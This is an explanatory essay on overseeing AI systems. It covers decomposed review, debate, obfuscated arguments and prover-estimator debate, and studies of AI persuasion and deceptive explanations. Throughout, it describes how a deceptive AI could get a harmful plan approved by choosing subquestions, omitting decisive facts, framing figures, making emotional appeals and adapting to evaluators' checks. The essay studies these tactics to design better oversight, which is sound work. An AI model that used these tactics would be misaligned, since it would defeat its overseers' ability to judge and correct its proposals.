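The First Circuit held that putting these questions to the jury was a prejudicial error. It noted that the federal rules provided for such questions in civil cases but not in criminal ones. More fundamentally, a judge in a civil trial may direct the jury's verdict if the evidence is one-sided enough, but a judge in a criminal trial may never order a jury to convict. The court reasoned that a judge who can't order a conviction shouldn't be able to bring one about indirectly. It thought the easiest way to obtain, and possibly force, a guilty verdict was to approach it in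 small steps. Each question may seem to require an answer that hurts the defendant, until a reluctant juror votes for a conviction that "in the large, he would have resisted". Other jurors may pressure him, but the judge has led him toward that verdict by choosing the questions.

The court anticipated the objection that, if each question is proper and the law is logical, a juror who follows the steps to their conclusion has simply applied the law correctly. It answered that a criminal jury acts as "the conscience of the community" and must be free to consider more than logic. The government argued that the jurors were to answer the questions only after agreeing on a guilty verdict. The court doubted that they would keep to that order, especially as the trial judge had told them that the questions would help to inform them about the issues. It set aside all four convictions, ordering acquittals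 for Spock and one other defendant on separate grounds and a new trial for the remaining two. One judge dissented from other parts of the decision but agreed about the questions.

The court acted on what the questions might do, and its opinion doesn't show that they changed anyone's vote. Later decisions also limited the principle. In *Heald v. Mullaney* (Campbell, 1974), the same court upheld a man's conviction for helping to plan a robbery. The trial judge had told the jury to answer two questions if it acquitted him, to record whether the reason was a failure of proof or a technical defence. The court upheld the conviction partly because neither question called for an answer that led towards guilt. Campbell, who wrote the opinion, declined to declare all special questions in criminal trials unconstitutional, though he thought their general use suspect. The Third Circuit, another federal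 appeals court, also described special verdicts in criminal cases as disfavoured but not forbidden. It traced some of the hostility towards them to a jury's power to acquit against both the law and the facts.

These cases suggest checking whether the answers to a list of subquestions can lead to only one conclusion. A reviewer who answers twelve questions of the form "Is this change acceptable?" can approve the plan piece by piece but has no natural place to object to the whole. The court's worry about the order of the questions also applies when an overseer wants both a decomposed and a holistic verdict. A trustee who has already worked through the list may no longer judge the plan independently, so she should reach her own verdict on the plan before seeing the list.

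The parallel with *Spock* is limited because those jurors had heard the entire trial, and the same people answered all ten questions. The danger was that their earlier answers would commit them to later ones. The twelve reviewers don't face that pressure, since each answers only one question, but they fail because none of them sees enough of the plan. The jurors were more like a single trustee whom an AI leads through a series of small agreements, so *Spock* is also a warning about the holistic route.

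The law lets a jury resist logic to protect defendants from the state, and it accepts some wrongful acquittals as a result. An overseer, by contrast, wants the right verdict on a plan, so a trustee's reluctance should count only to the extent that it responds to something real, perhaps something she knows but can't put into words. Still, the overseer too may prefer one kind of error, refusing a sound plan over approving a harmful one, because a fund can usually reconsider a plan it refused but may not be able to regain the power to reverse trades.

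A deceptive AI that writes the subquestions would search for the ones most likely to get its plan endorsed. Nobody in *Spock* accused the judge of choosing the ten questions that way to get a conviction.

### A split chosen by the overseer or by the AI

Whoever assigns the changes to reviewers can determine whether any reviewer is able to see the harm. Suppose that twelve changes are split evenly among four reviewers, and that only someone who reads all three dangerous changes can see the harm. If the split is random, the probability that one reviewer gets all three is 2/11 × 1/10 = 1/55, or about 1.8%. An AI that assigns the changes can reduce this to zero, while an overseer who suspects that the plan might affect reversals can raise it to 100% by giving all three to the same reviewer. Giving each reviewer more changes also helps. With two reviewers who read six each, the probability under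 a random split is about 18%.

An overseer who doesn't know what to look for can do no better than assign steps to reviewers at random. A random assignment is still safer than one the AI has chosen, and the overseer can repeat it. After 38 fresh random assignments to four reviewers, or 152 reviews in total, there is about a 50% chance that at least one reviewer has seen the dangerous combination of three steps, and that reviewer still has to notice the problem.

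The overseer may also have less control than it seems. When each reviewer judges one change, the AI has already decided what counts as one change, no matter who assigns the reviewers. The overseer can instead divide the review by the safeguards the fund needs to keep. "Who can stop a trade half an hour after it is placed?" is a small question, but answering it requires information about the signature rule, the desk and the settlement time. Interactions between changes are much less of a threat when each reviewer receives everything that bears on one safeguard.

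This approach has two weaknesses. Someone has to search the whole plan for everything relevant to the safeguard, and an AI doing the search can leave something out. Also, an AI that knows the overseer's list of safeguards can look for a plan that harms something not on the list, just as a model trained against a rubric might learn to satisfy the listed criteria and neglect the rest.

Methods for supervising advanced AI differ in who must divide a problem into subquestions. HCH and iterated amplification need a human who can come up with good subquestions. In debate, the debaters divide the problem and the human only has to check the division. Debate can therefore be used on problems too difficult for people to divide, but it also lets a dishonest debater choose how the problem is divided. In early trials with physics questions, the dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong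 way, then made claims that were individually true but, given that breakdown, led to the wrong answer. When the dishonest side went first, its opponent found this hard to rebut. Later rules had both sides present their arguments at the same time.

The debaters may also compete over which question comes next. Barnes and Christiano found that if the debater who picks the next question is chosen at random, a dishonest one can keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching a point that the judge can settle. They therefore make a debater give up a small part of its score for the right to choose. This discourages stalling but gives the judge no say in the questions.

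In iterated amplification, once the model that imitates the human expert takes over, most of the splits used in training come from an AI rather than the overseer. If that model were deceptive, it could mislead the overseer without giving any false answers, by leaving out the subquestion about how long the desk takes to act. A check of its answers would find nothing wrong. Comparing its subquestions with ones that people had written for the same plan might reveal the gap, but only if those people had thought to ask about the desk.

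## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The pension-fund plan is short enough that an honest opponent who has read it can point to the desk's two hours and the one-hour limit. In a longer argument, the opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran into such arguments in their debates and called them obfuscated. Even the AI that made the argument cannot locate the flawed step, so questioning it about each step would not expose a lie.

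### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and Christiano used people in every role. Two debaters defended different answers to a physics problem, such as one about icebergs or a ball on a string, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. Judges had to get five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the debate problems themselves.

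New rules dealt with evasion, ambiguity and misleading implications, but not with long arguments whose flaw nobody could find. A dishonest debater could often build a tree of claims in which nobody could tell, at the early branches, which half contained the mistake. Finding it meant reading every claim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They did not report how often these arguments led judges to choose the wrong side. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

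Honest debaters also needed long arguments. In the trees of honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, twenty or thirty claims covered less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Suppose the pension fund trades a thousand kinds of security, and an AI argues that staff will be able to reverse a mistaken trade in any of them. Its argument has one step for each kind. An honest opponent is confident, from long experience with such systems, that there is an exception somewhere, but doesn't know where, so it can only say that one of the thousand steps is probably wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same thing about a sound argument. If the judge checks a step at random, it will hold every time when the argument is sound, and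 999 times in 1,000 when one step is wrong.

The honest side could break the tie by convincing the judge that an opponent would be able to find a flaw if there were one, but often it can't. An expert may trust an argument because it resembles many that have worked before, and may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. An honest debater can't always present the reasoning that led to the answer either, because that reasoning may include shortcuts that only another expert would accept.

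### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is composite, meaning it has smaller factors, but no known method can find them in a practical amount of time.

The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test, gets the result "composite", and defends the test in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that a "composite" result is always correct. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

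The example needs a small repair because one of RSA-2048's two factors must be below its square root and the other above it, so the honest debater would know which claim to attack first. The dishonest debater can instead limit the search to numbers up to the square root, since every composite number has a prime factor in that range. It then claims there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. If the honest debater could always tell, it could narrow the range repeatedly until it had factored the number.

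Each claim splits into two more in the same way. If the factor is equally likely to be in either part at every split, a judge who chooses parts at random has less than a one in a million chance (1/2²⁰) of still being on the false branch after twenty splits. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof also contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. Failing to find an error would then be evidence for the proof, even though failing to find a factor would show little. They believe the obfuscated physics arguments are harder to tell from honest ones. They also point out that mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years.

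### What spot checks can find

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 50 different steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the judge would need to check 950 steps. More flaws make the judge's task much easier:

| Flawed steps out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 57 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

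These figures are correct only if the judge recognises every flaw they reach. A judge who recognises four in five of the flaws they reach would find the single flaw only 4% of the time.

After 50 clean checks, the judge can be fairly confident that the argument has fewer than about 57 flaws, which is enough if the conclusion would still hold with that many. Suppose the AI claims that the plan would have lowered the cost of most of last year's trades, and cites 1,000 trades, 900 of which would have been cheaper. Even a few hundred mistakes would leave a majority, so 50 checks are good evidence. But the claim that staff can reverse every kind of trade fails if one step fails, so the same 50 checks are very weak evidence for it.

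Step-by-step endorsement is therefore trustworthy for arguments short enough to check in full and for arguments that stay sound unless many steps fail. Barnes and Christiano reach the same conclusion, but they believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Debate was supposed to help with this problem, because a debater who knows where the flaw is can point the judge to it. Irving and his co-authors showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle questions whose full solution takes exponentially many steps. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. When that power is limited, according to Barnes and Christiano, an overseer can essentially trust only conclusions that could be verified with the debaters' own computing resources. Debate loses much of its advantage if the debaters could write out and check the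 whole argument themselves.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. One of the researchers explained in a reply to a reader that its version of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition containing questions that the model can't answer. An overseer who doesn't expand the whole tree of questions can't always tell such a decomposition, with a wrong final answer, from a good one with a right answer.

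### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers a question and splits its case into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In earlier versions of debate, the second AI had to choose which subclaim to attack.

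The rounds count down from d to 0. In round k, Bob has already given the current claim a probability p. Alice says whether p is too low (a = 1), about right (a = 0) or too high (a = −1), and splits the claim into subclaims. Bob estimates how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is, and a random draw from his estimates provides provisional answers. Let M be 1 if those answers would make the current claim true and 0 if they wouldn't. Alice then receives

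a(M − p) / ρᵏ,

and Bob loses the same amount. The number ρ (rho) describes how sensitive the argument is to errors. Because k falls by one each round, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ. In the last round, a human's judgement takes the place of M. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

Suppose Bob gives a 90% probability to the claim that the reversal desk can act before trades become final. Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into one about the desk's speed and another about settlement. If Bob's estimates for these imply only a 30% chance that the desk can act in time, he has been inconsistent, and Alice gains 0.6 times the round's stake on average. If she had said 90% was too low, she would have lost that amount.

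Now suppose that Alice's argument needs all ten of its steps and that exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every step then gets a probability of 90%, but the conclusion gets 0%. If Alice picks a step and says that 90% is too low, and the truth is later revealed, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Bob can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the error, and Alice doesn't benefit from hiding it so well that she can't find it herself.

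The theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob does. (If these conditions each fail on at most a share γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least 1 − 2γ of them.)
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

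With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/64 and an Alice who is right half the time at most 1/128 + η, so training should favour honesty as long as η is small. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a factor that depends on the size of the debate and η. That factor grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so Alice may split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

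Only the completeness half depends on stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. Removing the majority would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The majority can therefore fail with certainty when each favourable study has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4.

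For an argument that needs all of its steps, ρ equals the number of subclaims in each split. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels in the tree. A tree with three levels and ten subclaims in each split has 1,000 end points. If all ten subclaims are true and any majority of them would be enough, ρ is 2 and training needs about 8 debates. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 10 and training needs about 1,000 debates, which is no better than choosing branches at random.

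The definition of stability has already changed once. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed an error in the first version of the theorem. The revised version, from July 2026, measures errors by the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong, instead of the probability conditional on other subclaims.

The theorem alone does not provide a working safeguard. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him uses the true answers. Nobody has those in practice, so training would have to find him some other way. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving has said that if Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Finally, the guarantee is about average payoffs, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong.

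### Refusing false claims and accepting true ones

Barnes doubts that the new rules solve the problem she reported. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and she replied underneath that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She considered the paper's title a bit misleading and thought the protocol didn't handle the examples in the original report.

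Jacob Pfau, another researcher who works on debate, asked her why, since the theorem shows that a dishonest prover can't benefit. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. An overseer can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is doing that without also ignoring honest arguments with the same structure.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Irving replied that he agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't tell true from false when the argument is unstable, but say it then errs on the side of safety by rejecting the prover's case. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, though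 nobody has returned to the physics problems to test this.

Soundness helps an overseer facing a deceptive AI even without completeness, because it limits false endorsements. But a board that rejects every plan is also sound, so the protocol's value depends on how many good proposals have stable arguments. The fund's claim about most of last year's trades probably has a stable argument, but the claim that staff can reverse every kind of trade doesn't, at least in the form of a thousand necessary steps. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the exact, mathematical parts of an argument and leaving the debaters to argue about the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

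### A checker who makes mistakes

Prover-estimator debate treats the human's answer in the last round as the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead models the human as a verifier who sometimes gets a check wrong. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who can ask questions.

The method needs two bounds for every check. The false-pass bound q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The execution bound limits how often the person carries it out wrongly; call it e. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

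q′ = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/q′, and the person rejects the claim if any check fails. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers.

Some mathematical claims have checks that work wherever the error is. For instance, a person can test a claimed product of two matrices by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time (q = 0.5). If the person makes a mistake on 1% of checks, five checks are enough for δ = 5%. A true claim, honestly defended, passes all five with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

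Random checks of the thousand steps do far worse. A single exception gives q = 0.999, and with the same 1% rate of mistakes the person would need 3,025 passes in a row, about three times the work of reading every step once. The person would almost certainly reject a true claim by mistake, since 0.99 to the power of 3,025 is practically zero. Human error therefore tightens the earlier limit, because each extra check against false claims is also another chance to reject a true one.

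Both bounds need justification. The structure of a task can supply q, as it does for the matrices. The execution bound is harder to justify because it must hold whatever the AI answers. A person who misreads 1% of ordinary records might misread far more of those an AI has laid out to confuse them.

### Experiments so far

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a negative result for prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou describe their study as the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a small model with about one billion parameters, and they debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger language models stood in for the human judge at the end. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator learned to match these models' verdicts on subclaims, and the prover earned rewards for exposing the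 estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

Training did not make the models reliably honest. They either settled into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without ordinary training ever finding the honest strategy, and they argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. Still, their base model sometimes failed to state a valid probability when asked for one. They also chose questions that any competent reader could answer, so the study provides little evidence about arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

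The only tests of the interactive-proof method are simulations in which one language model questions another about difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models but not for others, answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend. No people took part, so these tests don't measure how often a person would carry out a check wrongly.

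No published experiment seems to have tried either method on human judges. Irving thinks most follow-up studies of scalable oversight have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and a standard of very reliably getting the answer right instead of just beating a baseline.

### Whether a single judge does better

A trustee who hears the whole case can reject it without finding the flaw. If she has the same experience with trading systems as the honest opponent, she may not believe that all thousand kinds of trade are reversible. But a reviewer who sees only one step has no reason to object if that step is correct.

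How much the checks should change her mind depends on how many flaws she expects the argument to have if its claim is false. Suppose she starts 10% confident in the claim, and 50 random checks find no flaws. If an argument for a false claim would have just one flaw, the checks had a 95% chance of missing it, so her confidence should rise only to about 10.5%. If it would have 100 flaws, her confidence should rise to about 96%. People who mostly read careless work may expect errors to be common. A deceptive AI benefits if the trustee expects many errors in an argument built to contain only one.

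Her general doubts, if well founded, can therefore protect her where spot checks can't. In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's report, one of the researchers raised the concern that someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy, but struggle to justify that feeling in a debate. A single judge with the same expertise could act on the feeling. But honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a trustee who distrusts all such arguments will reject good plans along with bad ones, much as prover-estimator debate does.

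She may also make the opposite mistake and treat a thousand careful steps as a sign of thoroughness. AI judges are known to favour longer answers, and the long-winded critic in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs won for that reason. In the main experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained on the verdicts of one AI judge earned steadily higher rewards, while its accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell. This shows that training can increase a single judge's approval even as accuracy falls, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of length or involve human judges.

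An opponent's help would strengthen the trustee's position if every bad argument had a usable rebuttal. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a form of debate that relies on such rebuttals, in which the judge weighs each contribution on its merits. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive rebuttal and loses two if the other side rebuts it in turn, so a debater does better by admitting defeat than by defending a lie. The scheme assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. It also depends on convincing false rebuttals being hard to find, because otherwise the judge can't tell an honest exchange from a dishonest one.

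Obfuscated arguments can satisfy the assumption and still defeat the scheme. The rebuttal to the dishonest claim about RSA-2048 is a single number of about 300 digits. Any judge with a computer could confirm it with one division, but neither debater can find it.

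## Persuasion, framing and emotional appeal before a single judge

An obfuscated argument can mislead even a judge who weighs every step on its merits. The trustee has a further weakness because she also responds to how the AI presents its case.

### What can move her verdict

An argument gives a judge evidence when the AI would be less able to make it if its conclusion were false. Suppose the AI tells the trustee that late settlement cost the fund £400,000 last year and attaches the invoices. It could not have produced genuine invoices if late settlement had cost nothing, so they should improve her view of the plan. But the plan is still harmful, and true information about only one side of the question can lead her to endorse it wrongly.

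Other arguments persuade while providing little evidence. Suppose the trustee starts out 50% confident that the plan is safe, and the AI gives her forty fluent, well-organised pages arguing for it. If the AI could write such pages for 95% of safe plans and 90% of harmful ones, her confidence should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If she finishes reading at 85%, the other 34 points came from length, fluency or a confident tone, which are almost no evidence that the plan is safe.

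Framing can change a judge's verdict without changing the facts. Suppose 31 of the fund's 31,000 trades last year were mistakes, all small enough for the new rules to cover. The AI can tell the trustee that under the plan 99.9% of trades will end as intended, or that about 31 trades a year will end as mistakes nobody can reverse. Anyone who knows the number of trades can work out either statement from the other. The trustee's verdict depends on the wording if they would approve the plan after hearing the percentage but reject it after hearing the count.

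An emotional appeal persuades by evoking a feeling such as pity, fear or pride. The AI might describe a retired bus driver whose pension arrived nine days late because a trade was slow to settle, and who borrowed from his daughter to pay the rent. The story may inform the trustee as well as move her, if pity makes her notice a real hardship that she would have skimmed past in a table of settlement times.

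### Leaving out the decisive fact

Selective disclosure means making only true statements while omitting the fact that would settle the question. The AI did this when it described the reversal desk but left out the one-hour limit. The trustee is better placed to notice the omission than a reviewer who checks one statement at a time, because the limit appears somewhere in the plan and the AI can only steer her attention away from it. How well that works depends on whether she reads the plan itself or lets the AI's explanation guide her through it.

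Careful reading won't help if the plan doesn't contain the fact either. If, for example, the limit is in a clearing bank's contract that the plan cites but doesn't quote, she has to ask the AI. Asking "How long will staff have to reverse a mistaken trade?" forces it to disclose the limit, refuse to answer or state a falsehood that she can check, but she has to think of the question. A broader question, such as "What have you left out that might change my mind?", needs less foresight, though the AI can answer with a dozen minor drawbacks and leave out the limit.

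The judge can also treat an omission as evidence. An AI that wants her approval would mention any fact that helped, so if twelve pages on reversals give no figure for the time available, the figure is probably bad. She can infer this only if she notices the gap and knows that the AI chose its material to win her over.

### A test for unreasonably compelling arguments

Christiano worried that an AI more intelligent than its judge might find "unreasonably compelling" arguments, which convince the judge without being good grounds for the conclusion. At the extreme, such arguments might convince her of almost anything.

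His test for them begins with a judge who reasons well. If someone told her that she was about to hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe its conclusion, she could accept the conclusion at once. So if an argument has convinced her properly, learning exactly how it did so shouldn't change her mind. The test is whether the judge, fully understanding how she was convinced, would think that she should have been.

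Suppose the trustee learns that the bus driver's story turned her from doubtful to willing, and that faster settlement would have paid him on time. She would probably stand by her reaction, since late payments hurt members and the plan would reduce them. Suppose instead the AI had told her that the analyst who drafted the plan worked on it throughout her husband's illness, and that a refusal would break her heart. The trustee would be embarrassed to discover that this had decided her vote, because the analyst's troubles, though they deserve sympathy, have no bearing on whether staff can reverse a trade.

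Even a relevant appeal can have too much influence. The trustee's pity for one man may have outweighed a risk to 40,000 members whom nobody described. She can accept that his story should have counted and still find that it counted for too much. The test therefore has to cover how much an argument moved her, as well as whether it should have moved her.

It also has to cover what the AI did. A trustee who heard only true and relevant facts could recheck every step of her reasoning and find it sound. She would withdraw her approval only if she learned that the AI had left out the one-hour limit because she would have objected to it. With framing, the test can show the trustee that hearing the percentage led her to approve a plan she would have rejected if she had heard the count, but it can't show her which verdict to keep.

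An adversary might construct an argument that convinces the judge and still seems convincing when she examines how it convinced her, when she examines that examination, and so on at every level. Christiano saw this as a possible limit on how secure a judge could become. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived every level should be called unreasonable. By the full-information standard, the judge's endorsement could still be false if a fact she never learned would have reversed her verdict.

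The test is also hard to carry out. A judge can't observe everything that changed her mind, and an AI that offers to explain the change gets another chance to persuade her.

### How far AI can sway people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the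 debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Under these limits, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

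People also couldn't tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This matters more for false endorsement than the shift in opinion does, because people who can't tell false claims from true ones are open to deception. A policy question often has no agreed answer, so somebody who changes her mind after hearing 37 claims may have learned something.

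The trials provide little evidence that emotional appeals made the difference. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the rest. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weak evidence about the effect of emotional appeals. In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. People rated the AI as more emotionally moving than the fundraisers, but they also rated it higher on everything else. Hackenburg and colleagues think these higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having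 been convinced.

Unlike the trustee, these people weren't told whether their partner was human, let alone that it might want them to approve something harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but a label is a much weaker warning than the trustee would have. Even among people who knew more about the issue, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew relatively little.

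Time may help the trustee, since five to ten months after the conversations the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although nobody measured how much remained after a week. She could also impose the researchers' limits by accepting only short messages with a pause between them. These limits would remove the AI's lead over world-class debaters, but it would still be about as persuasive as they are.

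### Explanations for false claims

An AI's false claim can be more persuasive with an explanation, even though the explanation gives the judge another chance to spot the deception. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanations on 1,192 people in the United States in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Each person rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale, received feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive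 explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may arise because people who have already rated a headline correctly can change their rating more when the AI disagrees with them than when it agrees. The trivia materials also contain at least one mistake. A printed example labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This doesn't affect the results for headlines.

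Qualities that a fund might look for in a trustee gave no clear protection against deceptive explanations. The researchers found no significant evidence that people who did better on three puzzles that reward distrusting one's first answer were harder to mislead. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

People were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, wouldn't have established it. A judge who sees the reason and the conclusion together can notice such a gap. But a deceptive AI can give a false reason that would support the conclusion if it were true, and then the judge has to check the facts. The participants had little reason to check anything, because they learned only afterwards that some of the feedback was deceptive. A trustee who had been warned would have a reason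 to check the facts and a week to do so.

### Judges working against the clock

An AI can also learn a judge's weaknesses from training. Missing text cast doubt on Wen and colleagues' story results, but it can't explain their results for computer programs.

In a pilot, the student evaluators tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs. The researchers imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Ten students then judged programs that the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Their error rate was 31.3% on programs from before training and 45.7% on programs from after. The later programs were less readable and had fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and some faulty ones passed every test the students devised. Because the researchers designed the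 reward around one known weakness, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary human feedback has the same effect.

On the story questions, raters reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. A reader who knows the whole story can catch cherry-picking, which is a form of selective disclosure, but these raters had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. The reward model never saw the story, so it could not penalise a made-up quotation, which might explain the invented evidence.

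A trustee with a week could read every page of the plan. Wen and colleagues don't show what she would miss, and their raters' errors probably overstate how much. But their programming result suggests that extra time wouldn't fully protect her, because an AI could also adapt to the checks an unhurried trustee usually makes.

### The same argument in two settings

Neither the persuasion trials nor the experiment on explanations kept the facts constant and changed only the presentation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) came closer, using AI judges. They gave eight language models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense, and paired each model's answer with another model's argument for a conflicting answer. In one condition, the model received this argument as a user's reply to the answer it had just given. In the other, it saw both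 answers side by side and chose the better one. The models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a reply, though the argument was the same.

Detailed reasoning made the models more likely to change their answers, even when it led to a wrong conclusion. But they changed their answers more readily in response to casual remarks than to formal critiques, even when the remark offered little or no justification. Around half of the models' original answers were right, so changing the answer was sometimes correct. The two conditions also differed in more than wording, because a model in conversation may agree with a user to please them, whereas a model comparing two answers has no user to please.

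This suggests that an overseer who uses an AI judge could take an easy precaution by giving the judge the proposal and the case against it together, instead of letting the proposer argue with the judge in conversation. A human trustee might benefit from the same arrangement, but Kim and Khashabi did not test people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes earlier findings that AI judges can also be swayed by an answer's position or its resemblance to their own.

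### Whether an opponent protects the judge

Someone has to argue against the proposal, and in debate another AI does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which people could question the AI, using 507 people across five experiments. The questions concerned scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, saw the AI's arguments and chose again. After people read a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence grew.

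The debate result is encouraging but modest. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after, and 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more false beliefs to correct. The design also made consultancy look weak, because the AI argued for each statement in separate sessions, so a judge who always believed it would have been right about half the time.

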